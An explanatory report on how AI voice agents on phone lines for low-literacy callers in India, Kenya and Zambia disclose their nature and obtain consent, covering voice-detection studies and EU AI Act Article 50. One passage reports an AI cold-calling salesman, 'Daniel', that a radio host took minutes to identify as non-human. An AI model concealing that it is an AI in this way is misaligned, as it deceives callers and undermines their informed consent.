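# Disclosure and consent when an AI speaks by phone to people with low literacy

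## What changes when an AI speaks to someone who cannot read a notice?

Anyone who runs a digital service has to tell users what they are dealing with and, for some purposes, ask their permission. Websites and apps do this mostly in writing, with a label, a link to a privacy policy or a box to tick. A growing number of AI services answer ordinary phone calls instead, and many are meant for people who read little or not at all. The operator of such a service, meaning the company, agency or charity that runs the line and instructs the AI, can use only sound to explain what the caller has reached and what will happen to what they say.

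India has a national service of this kind, a farm advice platform called Bharat-VISTAAR. The government launched it on 17 February 2026, according to *National Launch of BharatVistaar at Jaipur* (2026), a notice from the state rice research institute ICAR-CRRI. The Free Press Journal reports that farmers dial 155261 from any mobile phone and ask an assistant named Bharati about pests, fertiliser or subsidies. In Rwanda, people on the MTN network dial three digits and ask questions in Kinyarwanda.

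Bharati is a voice agent, an AI system that holds open-ended spoken conversations. Voice agents are usually built on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Interactive voice response (IVR), an older technology, plays recorded prompts and takes key presses or short spoken answers.

### One call, step by step

Suppose a maize grower finds caterpillars chewing the leaves of her plants. She dials the short code on a basic keypad phone with a very small display, and while she waits she hears only a ringing tone. With an app, she would already have had to stop at a description in the app store, a sign-up screen with a box to tick, and the phone's request to let the app use the microphone.

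The caller then hears a greeting. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar call, from a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, using a design common to five advisory services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The greeting explains what the service does and may give an example question. The paper's description of the greeting doesn't mention AI or recording. Anything the caller is told about either before she speaks has to fit into those few seconds.

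She asks in her own language what to do about the caterpillars. Software turns her speech into text, and in most of these services a second program translates it into English. Another step identifies the crop and whether the answer needs outside data, such as a weather forecast. The question then goes to a language model along with relevant passages from a library of farming manuals and official guidance. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes wrong answers less common but does not eliminate them. The model writes a reply, the translation program puts it back into her language, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Collis and colleagues put the wait at five to eight seconds.

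An app can display the question as the software heard it, so that the user might catch errors. Collis and colleagues report a Hindi word for mushroom that came out as "mosquitoes", and a word for paddy that translation systems took for "money". An app can put a small "AI-generated" label under the reply. It can also name its sources, as the MahaVISTAAR chatbot in the state of Maharashtra does, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). On the phone, each of these becomes another sentence to listen to. Answers have to stay short if callers are to follow them, so each added sentence leaves less time for the advice.

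### What a page does that a voice cannot, and the reverse

Someone who receives a written notice can keep it, reread a hard sentence, skip to the part about money, or hand it to a daughter who reads better. Few people read privacy policies, but they can still consult the text if something goes wrong.

A caller cannot skim a spoken notice or look back at it, and must follow it in the speaker's order and at the speaker's pace. At 150 words a minute, a 1,500-word privacy policy takes ten minutes to read aloud, and the caller pays for all ten if the call costs money. She can ask for a repeat, but a voice agent must first recognise the request, and she then waits several more seconds. If she later wants her brother's opinion on what she agreed to, she has to repeat it from memory.

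A voice also adds tone and time pressure that a written notice lacks. "We record this call, is that all right?" can sound like a real question or a formality, depending on how it is spoken, and a transcript would not show the difference. In conversation, people usually reply within a fraction of a second, and a longer silence begins to sound like reluctance or confusion. A tick box doesn't create that pressure. Most people also find it awkward to leave a spoken question unanswered, and more awkward to say no than yes, particularly to someone who is about to help them. None of this proves that callers agree by phone to things they would refuse on paper, and plenty of people tick boxes without thinking, but it is a reason not to treat a spoken "yes" as equivalent to a ticked box.

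Other people may also be listening. *Why Voice-Only Interfaces Are Failing Small Businesses in LMICs* (Vota, 2026) describes a trial of Dukawalla, a voice assistant for record-keeping, in seven small businesses in Nairobi. When shopkeepers dictated their sales, customers objected to hearing their purchases read out. A farmer faces a similar problem if she must agree aloud, in front of relatives, to share information about her health or debts. Letting her press a key instead would give her some privacy.

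One large advantage of speech over a printed notice is that the caller can ask what a word means. If a caller doesn't understand "recording", a voice agent can explain it again in simpler terms, provided it understands the question.

### Who cannot use the written notice

In 2024, 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy, and two-thirds of them were women, according to UNESCO figures in UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*. UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026) gave the same number this September. Worldwide, 88% of adults can read and write, but only 69% can in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*.

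Those figures count as literate anyone who can read and write a simple sentence about daily life. Our World in Data warns in *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) that this measure does not show whether someone can fill out a job application or follow written health instructions. Understanding a consent notice is closer to those tasks than to reading a simple sentence, so the number of people who cannot use one must be well above 739 million, though nobody seems to have counted them.

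*How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, an OECD report on surveys in richer countries, puts 31% of adults in OECD member countries at or below the lowest full level in literacy or numeracy. People at that level typically struggle to find one clearly stated fact in a short text or to fill in a basic form. The figure includes people who are weak only with numbers, so it somewhat overstates the reading problem. Most of the group can understand basic sentences, but according to the OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy*, they lack fluency, so every line takes effort.

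Low literacy here means reading too poorly or too slowly to use a written notice. It is not a sign of low intelligence or of lacking the legal capacity to consent. Designers confuse it with two other difficulties that often accompany it, and callers are worse off as a result.

One barrier is low familiarity with digital devices, which UN statisticians track separately from literacy by asking whether people have recently carried out certain tasks. In the countries that report data, only 57% of internet users have at least basic skills in online safety, although most internet users can presumably read. A retired schoolteacher may read well but not know that a computer can hold a conversation, or that a company might keep a recording of her voice for years. Reading a notice to her slowly will not help much if it assumes she knows what an AI is.

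The other difficulty is hearing a notice in a second language. When OECD surveyors met people who could not take the full test because of a language barrier, they gave them a short questionnaire available in 43 languages. Of those who answered it, 91% came from outside the country and 31% had a qualification beyond secondary school, so they were often educated people who did not know the test language well enough. Phone services create the same problem. Bharati spoke only Hindi and English at its launch, so a Telugu-speaking farmer had to hear any notice in a second language, however well she read Telugu. In November 2026 the state government of Telangana promised its farmers AI advice in Telugu, according to the Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy.

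Many fluent readers also cannot read a notice when they are on the phone. A blind person with a basic phone cannot have software read a notice aloud, pause it and go back, as they could with a smartphone. Sulakshana Gupta, who works for Viamo, a company that sells voice services, writes in ICTworks' *Why Simple Voice Technology Still Matters for Digital Inclusion* (2025) that farmers often struggle with text messages because their eyesight is poor, and that they rarely scroll past the first screen. Collis and colleagues found phone lines indispensable for reaching women farmers and the elderly.

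Speaking the notice does not guarantee that people will understand it. In a survey of more than 800 farmers who had used the services in Kenya and Bihar, a third had trouble understanding the information, and those with less schooling were more likely to report this. The share is probably higher among ordinary callers, because the sample was better educated than most smallholders, with 30% reporting a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification.

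### Recorded menus, voice agents and who places the call

Voice agents often run on phone equipment built for interactive voice response (IVR), and people in the field call both technologies IVR. IndiaAI's *FarmAdvice* describes an "IVR-based" service for 26,000 Nigerian smallholders in which generative AI composes the advice. A caller may press a key to choose a language and, within a minute, be talking to a language model, with no signal that the technology has changed.

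A recorded notice is the same for every caller, so a lawyer can approve the wording and a researcher can test it, but it cannot answer questions. A language model can answer them, but it can also reword the notice or leave part of it out. The operator can prevent this by playing a fixed recording before handing the call over to the model.

Who places the call also matters. On an inbound call, the farmer picks the moment, has a purpose and knows roughly whom she is calling. On an outbound call, she may be cooking or minding a child, the phone may belong to her husband, and she has no particular reason to believe the voice when it says it is calling from a ministry or a bank. The operator has more to explain, and the farmer has less patience for listening. But on an inbound call, she is calling because she needs something, so it is hard for her to refuse when the service asks for permission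 before answering her question.

Shared phones complicate both disclosure and consent. Gupta points out that several family members may use one handset. If the operator records permission by phone number, that permission might cover a wife or son who was never asked.

### Three duties that come apart

An operator has three duties to the caller: to disclose, to obtain informed consent and to avoid undue persuasion. Disclosure means telling her that she is talking to an AI and whom it speaks for. Informed consent is permission she gives freely, understanding what she agrees to. Undue persuasion is influence that works through deception, pressure or her weaknesses instead of through reasons she can weigh. The law largely covers these duties in separate rules, and a service can do well on one and badly on another.

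If the greeting clearly tells the maize grower that she has reached a computer program run by the ministry of agriculture, the operator has met the need for disclosure. But it does not have her consent if it then keeps her question and uses it to train speech software without asking her. Operators may be tempted to do this because good recordings of farmers are scarce. Babu and Ramadugo, in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, describe how Farm Vaidya, an Indian start-up that Ramadugo heads, found that open-source speech software got half or more of farmers' speech wrong. The company gathered more than 30,000 hours of farm conversation in each of ten languages to train better software. The article explains why the recordings were necessary but does not describe how the farmers agreed to them.

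Suppose the operator asks for consent, the caller agrees, and the voice then recommends a pesticide. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, imagines a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that ruins maize, and recommends a spray she cannot afford. That advice is unhelpful, but it is not undue influence. It would be if the voice told her without grounds that her crop would be dead by Friday, or steered her to one brand because the maker paid for the phone line. Pethe notes that farm supply shops are far from neutral advisers, since their sales depend on what they recommend. An AI paid for by a shop has the same conflict of interest, and a caller with nobody else to ask would find it hard to notice. Gupta watched a first-time grandmother in Rwanda ask an AI how often her daughter should breastfeed. When Gupta asked whom she would have consulted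 before, the grandmother said, "No one, only God."

Conversely, an AI can give honest advice but do a poor job of disclosing that it is an AI. Farmers told Farm Vaidya that even correct answers felt unnatural when they sounded like a textbook, so the company trained its system on recorded talks between scientists and farmers until the conversation came across as human. Babu and Ramadugo present this as a gain in usability, and it probably is one, since people follow familiar speech more easily, but it also makes the machine easier to mistake for a person. A farmer who takes the voice for an agronomist may get sound advice, without any pressure, and still not know that she was talking to an AI.

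## Do callers know they are talking to an AI?

A farmer might mistake a voice agent for an agronomist because it sounds like one, or because she has never heard that a computer can hold a conversation. Many experiments have tested whether people can tell that a voice is synthetic, mostly out of concern about fraud. It is harder to find out what callers think is answering them, and much of the evidence about people with little schooling comes from how they use a service.

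### Can people hear the difference?

In the usual experiment, volunteers hear short recordings of real and synthetic voices and label each one "human" or "AI". The synthetic voice may be a clone of a particular person or a generic voice. Researchers often test clones because criminals use them to impersonate people, but an advice line has little reason to clone anyone.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans with commercial software from ElevenLabs. They played a mixture of clones and real recordings, most of them a sentence long, to 300 online volunteers. The volunteers recognised the clones as AI 60.8% of the time and the real voices as human 67.4% of the time, where guessing would have scored 50%. About a fifth of them did no better than guessing on the clones. Unlike a caller, the volunteers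 knew that some of the voices were AI and had first heard two labelled examples of each kind. Barrington and colleagues expect people to do worse in ordinary life, when they are not concentrating on the voice.

Generic AI voices are easier to recognise as AI than voice clones, at least in a clean recording. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 50 British listeners in each. When listeners heard generic AI voices mixed with real ones, they labelled as human 41% of the generic voices and 81% of the real ones. When listeners heard clones mixed with the same real recordings, they labelled as human 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices.

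Percentages like these can mislead, because a listener who answers "human" every time gets every real voice right without hearing any difference. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A listener's score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real voices they call human and F is the share of AI voices they call human. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who hears no difference scores 0, however often they say "human". For the cloned voices, the score was 0.31 − 0.20, or about 0.1, which Lavan and colleagues could not distinguish statistically from zero. For the generic AI voices, the average score was 1.3, so listeners could tell them from real voices, but they still called four in ten of them human.

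These judgements are also unstable. Both experiments used the same real recordings, but listeners judged 81% of them to be human in one and 62% in the other. They seem to have doubted real people more when the artificial voices were better.

A generic voice on an advice line could be harder to recognise as AI than the ones in this test. Lavan and colleagues used sentences from a passage about rainbows and removed breaths and hesitations from every recording. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) instead wrote short scripts that sounded like the start of a scam call, with "um", "uh" and small pauses in the text, and had two stock AI voices and two American men read them. Their 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time. For six of the eight AI clips, most listeners thought the speaker was human, and for five of the eight human clips, most thought it was AI.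 To explain their answers, listeners often pointed to pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI clips had too. The study is very small, and with only four speakers the result may depend heavily on those particular voices. Still, it suggests that a conversational manner removes some of the clues people rely on, and Farm Vaidya, the Indian start-up, worked to give its farm adviser that kind of manner.

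The largest of these studies, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online game that included speech from 138 synthesis systems. Players detected 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in the game's 2021 version. They recognised only 64.1% of the real voices, down from 72.7%. Fake voices from commercial products were the hardest to detect, at 61.3%.

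Müller and Choong conclude that people have not become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have become more suspicious of real speech. That seems slightly generous, because players who say "fake" more often should catch more fakes, and these players did not. d′, calculated from the overall percentages, fell from about 1.2 to about 0.9, so players also became worse at telling people from machines. However, the newer game used different voices, which may explain some of the drop.

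*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* summarises an experiment in which 4,100 American adults heard or read simulated scam calls. Those who heard AI callers correctly identified them 70.3% of the time, but participants recognised human callers as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the scenario. A good deal of the high score on AI callers therefore comes from a general suspicion of callers. People who often used AI did no better than people who never had, so a farmer who has never tried a chatbot may not be at much of a disadvantage in recognising an AI caller.

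### Can people learn to hear it?

Results so far suggest that a little practice may not be enough for operators to teach callers to recognise an AI voice. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, tested 30 young Mandarin speakers before and after a twelve-minute session in which they heard voices labelled "human" or "AI". The listeners did poorly both times and improved very little. After the training, scalp electrodes recorded different brain responses to human and synthetic speech, but the listeners could not use that difference to answer correctly.

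In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark any part of a recording that they thought was synthetic. On entirely synthetic recordings, participants did worse than chance. Their ratings of how mechanical or expressive a voice sounded varied with the type of recording, so they heard a difference but didn't recognise it as a sign of AI. Labels about a recording's origin made no overall difference to how well they did.

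Immediate feedback after every answer helps somewhat more. In Müller and Choong's game, which gave such feedback, accuracy was 67% over the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than fifteen. It then levelled off. Professional training does not guarantee detection either. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) tested two practising forensic voice examiners, whose work includes comparing recordings for criminal cases. The examiners detected less of the newer synthetic speech in both English and Czech.

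An AI voice may be easier to recognise in a longer conversation. When Barrington and colleagues tested a further 30 people on a new set of clips, median accuracy was 56.7% for sentences read from a script and 76.7% for answers the original speaker had improvised. Longer clips were also somewhat easier. The researchers suggest that anyone suspicious of a caller should ask open-ended questions and keep the voice talking, but this takes time. *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026), from the Australian research centre ADM+S, describes an ABC Radio host in Brisbane who needed several minutes to realise that "Daniel", a property salesman who had called him or her, was an AI. A short call, such as a farmer's single question about caterpillars, may end before the farmer can tell.

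### Phone lines, other languages and the missing listeners

Listeners heard most of these recordings as clean audio on a computer, but a mobile call compresses the voice heavily. In 2021, Terblanche, Harrison and Gully simulated a poor mobile connection, a bad internet call and a noisy restaurant, and analysed the answers of 165 listeners (*Human spoofing detection performance on degraded speech*). Across all conditions, the listeners were right 56% of the time.

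The simulated mobile line helped the two weakest synthetic voices most, raising the share of the time they passed for human from about 20% in clean audio to about 45%. The best synthetic voice, which dated from 2019, sounded at least as human as the real speakers in every condition. Real speech sounded less natural over the mobile line than in a noisy restaurant.

Services for people with little schooling may use a stilted synthetic voice, because good speech synthesis exists in only a few languages. A farmer who hears one may still not realise that it is a machine. A bad line hides some of the stiltedness, and she may attribute the rest to the connection or to a speaker from another district, although none of these experiments tested that.

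Listening in a second language seems to make little difference to how well people detect an AI voice, though the findings conflict. San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, had 28 Spanish and 26 Japanese speakers judge clips in both languages, and hardly any of them knew the other language. They were right 59% of the time overall, close to what Barrington and colleagues found with English speakers listening to English. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, tested 529 people in English or Mandarin and found fakes equally easy to spot in either. However, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites earlier work in which native speakers were better at detecting clones in their own language. Terblanche and colleagues also found that listeners from the United Kingdom were 1.35 times more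 likely to be right about the English and Scottish accents in their test. A Telugu speaker who hears Bharati in Hindi is therefore probably at a small disadvantage, if any.

The effect of age on detecting AI voices is just as unclear, which matters because phone lines reach many older people. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an earlier version of the listening game in which older players were easier to fool. Müller and Choong found no such trend in the newer version, although their comparison stopped at age 49. In Terblanche and colleagues' test, people over 50 did better than young people on the mobile recordings.

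The volunteers also differ from the callers in a more basic way, because taking part required reading. Barrington, Lavan and Bhatti and their colleagues all recruited their listeners through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online research. Müller and Choong's players found a web page and chose to play. Participants had to follow written instructions on a screen, so a person who could not read would have had trouble starting. Nothing suggests that people with little schooling are worse at judging a voice, and the small effect of computer skills suggests they may do about as well as anyone else.

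Callers may lack the suspicion that the experiments create, because asking volunteers to choose between "human" and "AI" tells them that a computer can talk like a person. Barrington and colleagues came closer to everyday listening in a separate experiment. They played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked only whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker's voice, the listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time.

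The choice between "human" and "AI" also leaves out recordings. Regular callers to a recorded information service know that they can hear a human voice when no human is on the line. They could take a human-sounding voice agent for a live adviser, or for a recording of one that somehow fits their question. A caller who thinks it is a recording might correctly call it "a machine" without knowing that a computer has just composed the answer, and an experiment with only those two options cannot detect that mistake.

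The EU's AI Act does not require operators to disclose that a voice is an AI when this is obvious. On this evidence, few operators could claim that it is obvious with a good AI voice over the phone.

### Ask Viamo Anything

A phone service in Zambia gives some idea of how callers approach a voice agent outside the laboratory. *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025), written for the mobile phone industry's trade body, GSMA, describes the service. Viamo, the company behind the Rwandan service where the grandmother asked about breastfeeding, had run an information line in Zambia since 2015. MTN customers dial 667 and use their keypads to choose recorded messages about health, farming, money or the news, and they get ten free calls a month.

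In May 2023 Viamo added a feature called Ask Viamo Anything. The caller selects it from the menu and asks a question aloud, and a synthetic voice reads out ChatGPT's reply an average of three seconds later. By January 2025 about 36,000 people had asked about 614,000 questions, and 95% of the questions had received a response. Nearly 60% of the users were women.

Viamo first invited people who called 667 often, spent time on the line and preferred English, and it told them about the feature by text message. Many of these very experienced callers still recorded "empty" questions, which Deshpande attributes to their not fully understanding how to use the feature. The number of questions rose after Viamo added spoken examples of things a caller might ask.

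Examples helped, which suggests that many of the silent callers had not known what was expected of them, though a bad line or shyness could explain some of the silences. Years of recorded menus had taught callers to listen and press keys rather than speak. The examples showed them how to ask good questions, but not necessarily that an AI was answering.

Today, anyone who selects the feature first hears a prompt that explains what it is and how to use it, again with examples. Deshpande does not give the wording, so it is unclear whether callers hear the term "AI" or anything like it. Viamo chose the name "Ask Viamo" to encourage people to ask whatever they liked, and it suits that purpose. But the name refers only to the company, and could easily suggest that Viamo's staff know the answer.

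The menu makes this confusion more likely because callers reach the recorded messages and ChatGPT's answers through the same number, 667. Government agencies approve the recordings before callers can hear them, but nobody approves ChatGPT's answers, and Deshpande acknowledges that Viamo does not fully control their quality. Viamo filters out questions it considers harmful or sensitive. Since the pilot, it has also added tools to reduce invented answers and, for some services, to limit the AI to material from partner organisations. Deshpande notes that users of the new feature already trusted the company because they knew the old service. That trust was reasonable for the recordings, but callers had little way of knowing that the new feature worked differently.

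The stakes can be high. Deshpande gives examples of callers asking about the symptoms of HIV, what to do if they have them, and how soon treatment can begin. One user told interviewers about using the service to learn how to fight HIV.

### What the callers valued

GSMA interviewed users in Zambia and grouped what they liked under trust, detailed information, ease of searching and anonymity. None of these categories covers what users thought was answering them, but some of their remarks hint at it.

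Several users compared the service to a search engine that needed no mobile data. This is a fairly good rough idea of what an AI does, and better than taking it for a doctor. It is misleading in one respect, because a search engine shows where its results come from and lets the reader compare them, while the service gives a single answer. The users saw that single, clear summary as an advantage.

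They also preferred asking the AI to asking people they knew, because different people may give different answers. That concern is sensible, but a language model's answer can also change with the wording of the question, and may differ even when the wording is the same. A caller who asks once and hears a confident reply will not notice this.

In the first months, people with access to the new feature called the line 25 times on average, up from 5 over a similar period before it arrived. Deshpande takes frequent use, especially by women, as a possible sign of trust. It may well be one, though Viamo had picked these users for their enthusiasm and there was no comparison group. Even so, neither trust nor heavy use shows that callers know they are talking to an AI.

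Callers' beliefs match the design of the service least closely on anonymity. Users said they could ask about embarrassing or taboo subjects, including sexual and mental health, that they would not raise with other people. Deshpande adds that contact numbers "cannot be tracked to specific issues", which reassures people who share a phone at home. Yet the diagram of a typical call in the same publication shows data from the call feeding into later answers and helping to build a profile of the user in case she calls again.

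Both descriptions could be accurate if, for instance, Viamo keeps profiles under a code and stores phone numbers somewhere else. But a service has to recognise a returning caller to build a profile of her, and on a basic phone the obvious way to do that is by her number. On a shared phone, the profile might also combine a mother's questions with her son's. GSMA was able to sort questions by the caller's sex, so the questions came with some personal details. Viamo also offers its clients data on how people use its wider platform and what they prefer. Callers most likely had privacy from their families and neighbours, and they may have assumed they had the same privacy from the company.

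These callers were not typical of people with low literacy. The service worked only in English, which is Zambia's official language but the first language of about 2% of its people. In a sample of 344 daily users, 37% were under 18 and another 41% were between 18 and 24, though these ages are self-reported and shared phones make them less reliable. Many of the people GSMA interviewed used or planned to use the service for school or work, and some liked being able to play the answers aloud to classmates. Even these experienced, English-speaking callers needed examples before they knew what to do. An older farmer who never went to school will probably need at least as much help, and the interviews cannot show whether she would realize the voice was an AI.

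GSMA was not independent of Viamo, either. It has funded work by Viamo, and Deshpande wrote the case study "in close collaboration with the Viamo team". But Viamo calls the research independent in an undated letter to its partners. The letter also describes the service as an "AI companion" that could put a "doctor", an "agronomist" and a "teacher" in everyone's pocket. This description is meant for donors, not callers. The quotation marks around the professions are Viamo's own, and they would be lost if a caller heard the same description on the radio.

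### Easier to use, harder to notice

Research in India suggests that when a voice service is easy to use, people have few reasons to wonder what it is.

In India, people who read little or are new to digital devices can have trouble finding government welfare schemes. *First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces for Public Service Access* (R, Voora and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 15 people on low incomes tried two ways of getting the same information. One was myScheme, a government app in which users fill in forms. The other was Prabodhini, a prototype that lets people ask questions aloud and uses generative AI to answer from stored documents about the schemes. The researchers timed the tasks and asked people which version they preferred.

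R and colleagues concluded that Prabodhini suited these users better. They explain this partly through the "gulf of execution", a design research term for the gap between what someone wants to do and the steps a system requires. A woman who wants to know whether she qualifies for a widow's pension has to work out which boxes in a form express that, whereas she can simply ask a voice agent. They also describe the voice agent as a better match with users' "mental models", or expectations of how a thing works. But a voice agent can match people's expectations of a conversation very well and still leave them with a wrong idea of who or what they are talking to. The study had only 15 participants, all using the system for the first time. It can support the finding that they preferred speaking to filling in forms, but it provides little evidence about what they believed afterwards.

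Farm Vaidya's agent for Telugu-speaking farmers in south-east India, developed with technical advice from the International Food Policy Research Institute, follows the same approach. The lessons Babu and Ramadugo draw from the project include the importance of local vocabulary, natural conversation and trust. They also mention data governance and feedback from farmers. As the conversation becomes more natural, a farmer depends more on somebody telling her that she is talking to a computer.

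### Is "I am an AI" enough?

An operator should tell callers that the voice is an AI, because most of them will not reliably recognize it by ear. Someone who already uses chatbots has a rough idea that a computer composes the answers, that they can be wrong, and that a company may keep what she types or says. Hearing "I am an AI" reminds her of this.

A caller who has never heard the term "AI" learns much less from being told she is talking to one. She may take it for the name of the organisation or of the person speaking. If she has heard of AI only through enthusiastic publicity, she may conclude that she has reached something cleverer than a doctor. Saying "computer" instead would help, since more people know the word, but a caller may think computers don't make mistakes. The evidence from Zambia doesn't show how common these misunderstandings are, because the published findings cover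 only what users liked and how often they called.

Telling callers which ministry or company stands behind the line is enough for a recorded message, but not for answers composed by a language model. Hardly anyone can explain how a radio works, but listeners still judge sensibly whether to believe the news because they know the station and its reputation. Callers can judge a recorded message the same way, since someone at the ministry has presumably approved it. A language model composes its answer just before the caller hears it, so the ministry's name wrongly suggests that someone has checked it.

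The caller needs the facts that would change what she does, but she does not need to know how a language model works. If she knows that no health worker has heard her question or checked the reply, she has a reason to visit a clinic before acting on what the voice tells her about HIV. If she knows that the company keeps her question, she can decide whether to ask it. Hearing "I am an AI" gives her neither fact. It could even mislead her about privacy, because a caller who hears that no person is on the line may conclude that nobody will ever learn what she said.

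All of this has to fit into a greeting that lasts a few seconds. Viamo's experience is mildly encouraging, since a handful of spoken examples changed how people used the line. The company could tell that the examples worked because fewer callers stayed silent. But an operator's records look the same whether or not a caller understood that she was talking to an AI, because she asks her question and hangs up either way.

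## What must an AI on the phone say about itself by law?

An operator loses no business when callers misunderstand its notice, so whether they hear a proper one depends largely on the law.

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who interacts directly with an AI system must be told that it is an AI no later than the first interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. They are meant to help national authorities enforce it, but they aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

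### Who has to inform the caller

The duty falls on the "provider", which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A ministry that commissions a voice agent and runs it as its own line is a provider. A small clinic that rents a finished phone assistant under the vendor's brand is normally a "deployer", a body that uses the system under its own authority. In that case, the vendor has to make sure that patients learn they are talking to an AI.

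The vendor must build the notice into the product, so that callers hear it even if the clinic renting the system never thinks about disclosure. But the vendor may know nothing about the clinic's patients, including what languages they speak or how many went to school.

Article 50 covers phone conversations with a voice agent, whoever places the call, and a single question and answer counts as an interaction. It does not cover simple automatic responders that use no AI. The European Commission's examples are out-of-office emails and quick replies that follow fixed rules. A traditional IVR menu works in much the same way, so it should be exempt too.

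Many services combine recordings with AI, and their providers must disclose which outputs come from the AI. If Viamo ran its Zambian line in Europe, it could play the approved recordings without any notice, but it would have to notify callers before ChatGPT answered a question. A sentence at the start of the menu about the service "using AI" would probably be too vague, since the guidelines reject a similar general statement on a website that offers several services.

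The exemption for human involvement applies only if people properly review the AI's answers and send them to the caller themselves, so having a person on standby is not enough. Some services would be hard to classify, such as one that uses AI to understand a farmer's spoken question and then plays a recording made by an agronomist. The guidelines exclude AI that retrieves information without generating or changing any, but they include AI voice assistants.

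Researchers may conceal the AI in an experiment on whether people can tell a voice agent from a human, as long as the system serves only research. A pilot with real callers isn't exempt, because the Act's exclusion for testing before launch doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

### What the caller has to hear

In its guidelines, the European Commission recommends that phone calls begin with an explicit spoken statement, and gives the example "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone may help callers recognise the service but isn't sufficient alone. Neither is a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions, which a caller with a basic phone would never see. The Commission also rejects calling the system only an "assistant", and technical statements such as "this system uses LLMs" that don't explain what this means for the user.

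The Commission's example is a poor one for a caller who has never heard of AI, because she hears an abbreviation she does not know, followed by a word that usually means a person. However, the guidelines don't prescribe any wording, and they require that people be explicitly informed of the "artificial, non-human nature" of what they are talking to. "You are talking to a computer, not a person" seems to do this better, and a cautious provider could mention AI as well.

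The notice must also be "clear and distinguishable". Under the guidelines, a notice is clear if people will notice it, understand it easily and have access to it, and distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from other information. This is the closest the guidelines come to a standard for audible notices. They do not set a volume or speaking speed, but a notice read quickly between a welcome message and a list of menu options would be hard to defend.

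The provider should give the notice at least once at the start of an interactive session. Each person's first interaction counts separately, so on a shared phone, a notice the operator played last month may not count for today's caller.

The European Commission says in its guidelines that one prominent notice will usually be enough. It says reminders are likely to be needed in riskier situations, such as health, legal or financial advice and conversations with vulnerable people, but it doesn't say how often to repeat the notice. A three-minute call may have room for only one reminder, which would compete with the advice for the caller's attention.

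The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about it. If the grandmother in Rwanda had thanked the voice for its advice and called it "doctor", a service under EU law would have had to correct her. For callers who would never think to ask, this correction may be more useful than a disclosure in the greeting, because it comes when the misunderstanding shows. But it depends on the model detecting the confusion, and a caller can mistake the voice for a person's without saying anything that reveals it.

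Under the Commission's guidelines, AI agents are systems that carry out tasks for someone, such as making bookings, negotiating or buying things. They must disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, so a voice that rings farmers to sell them seed would have to name the seed company. That would help a farmer more than most of the other requirements, since it gives her a reason to weigh the advice differently. But Article 50(1), as the Commission summarises it, mentions only the fact that people are interacting with an AI. The duty to name the company therefore rests on the Commission's interpretation, which a company could challenge.

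If the voice is a "deep fake", a different rule requires the deployer to disclose it. A clinic that clones a popular nurse's voice for its calls would have to tell patients, in a way they can hear, that the voice is artificial. The provider must also mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it, but patients can't hear a digital watermark.

The European Commission's guidelines interpret "deep fake" broadly enough that a generic voice might qualify. The content need not resemble a particular person, as long as such a person could plausibly exist. It must also falsely appear authentic, and the deployer has to consider everyone who can be expected to hear it, including people with less digital or general knowledge. A clinic might therefore have to label a recorded message in a realistic synthetic voice, even though the patient cannot talk back. The guidelines list cloned podcast presenters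 as an example of a deep fake but do not mention an invented voice on a phone line, so this is far from settled.

### Does the AI Act protect people with low literacy?

Providers must take account of the characteristics of people who are vulnerable "due to their age" or a disability if the system is likely to interact with them, as a phone line open to the general public always is. The guidelines give children and the elderly as examples of people who are vulnerable because of age. Low literacy is not listed as a source of vulnerability, so the requirement does not cover a forty-year-old farmer who never went to school and has no disability.

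The accessibility rules do little for a sighted caller who cannot read, though they could help a blind caller. Article 50 requires notices to meet existing accessibility requirements but, according to the European Commission's guidelines, adds none of its own. The Commission points to two directives. One, judging by its title, covers the websites and mobile apps of public bodies, so it has little to offer someone on an ordinary phone line. The other covers products and services more generally, but the guidelines describe accessibility as a matter of people with disabilities.

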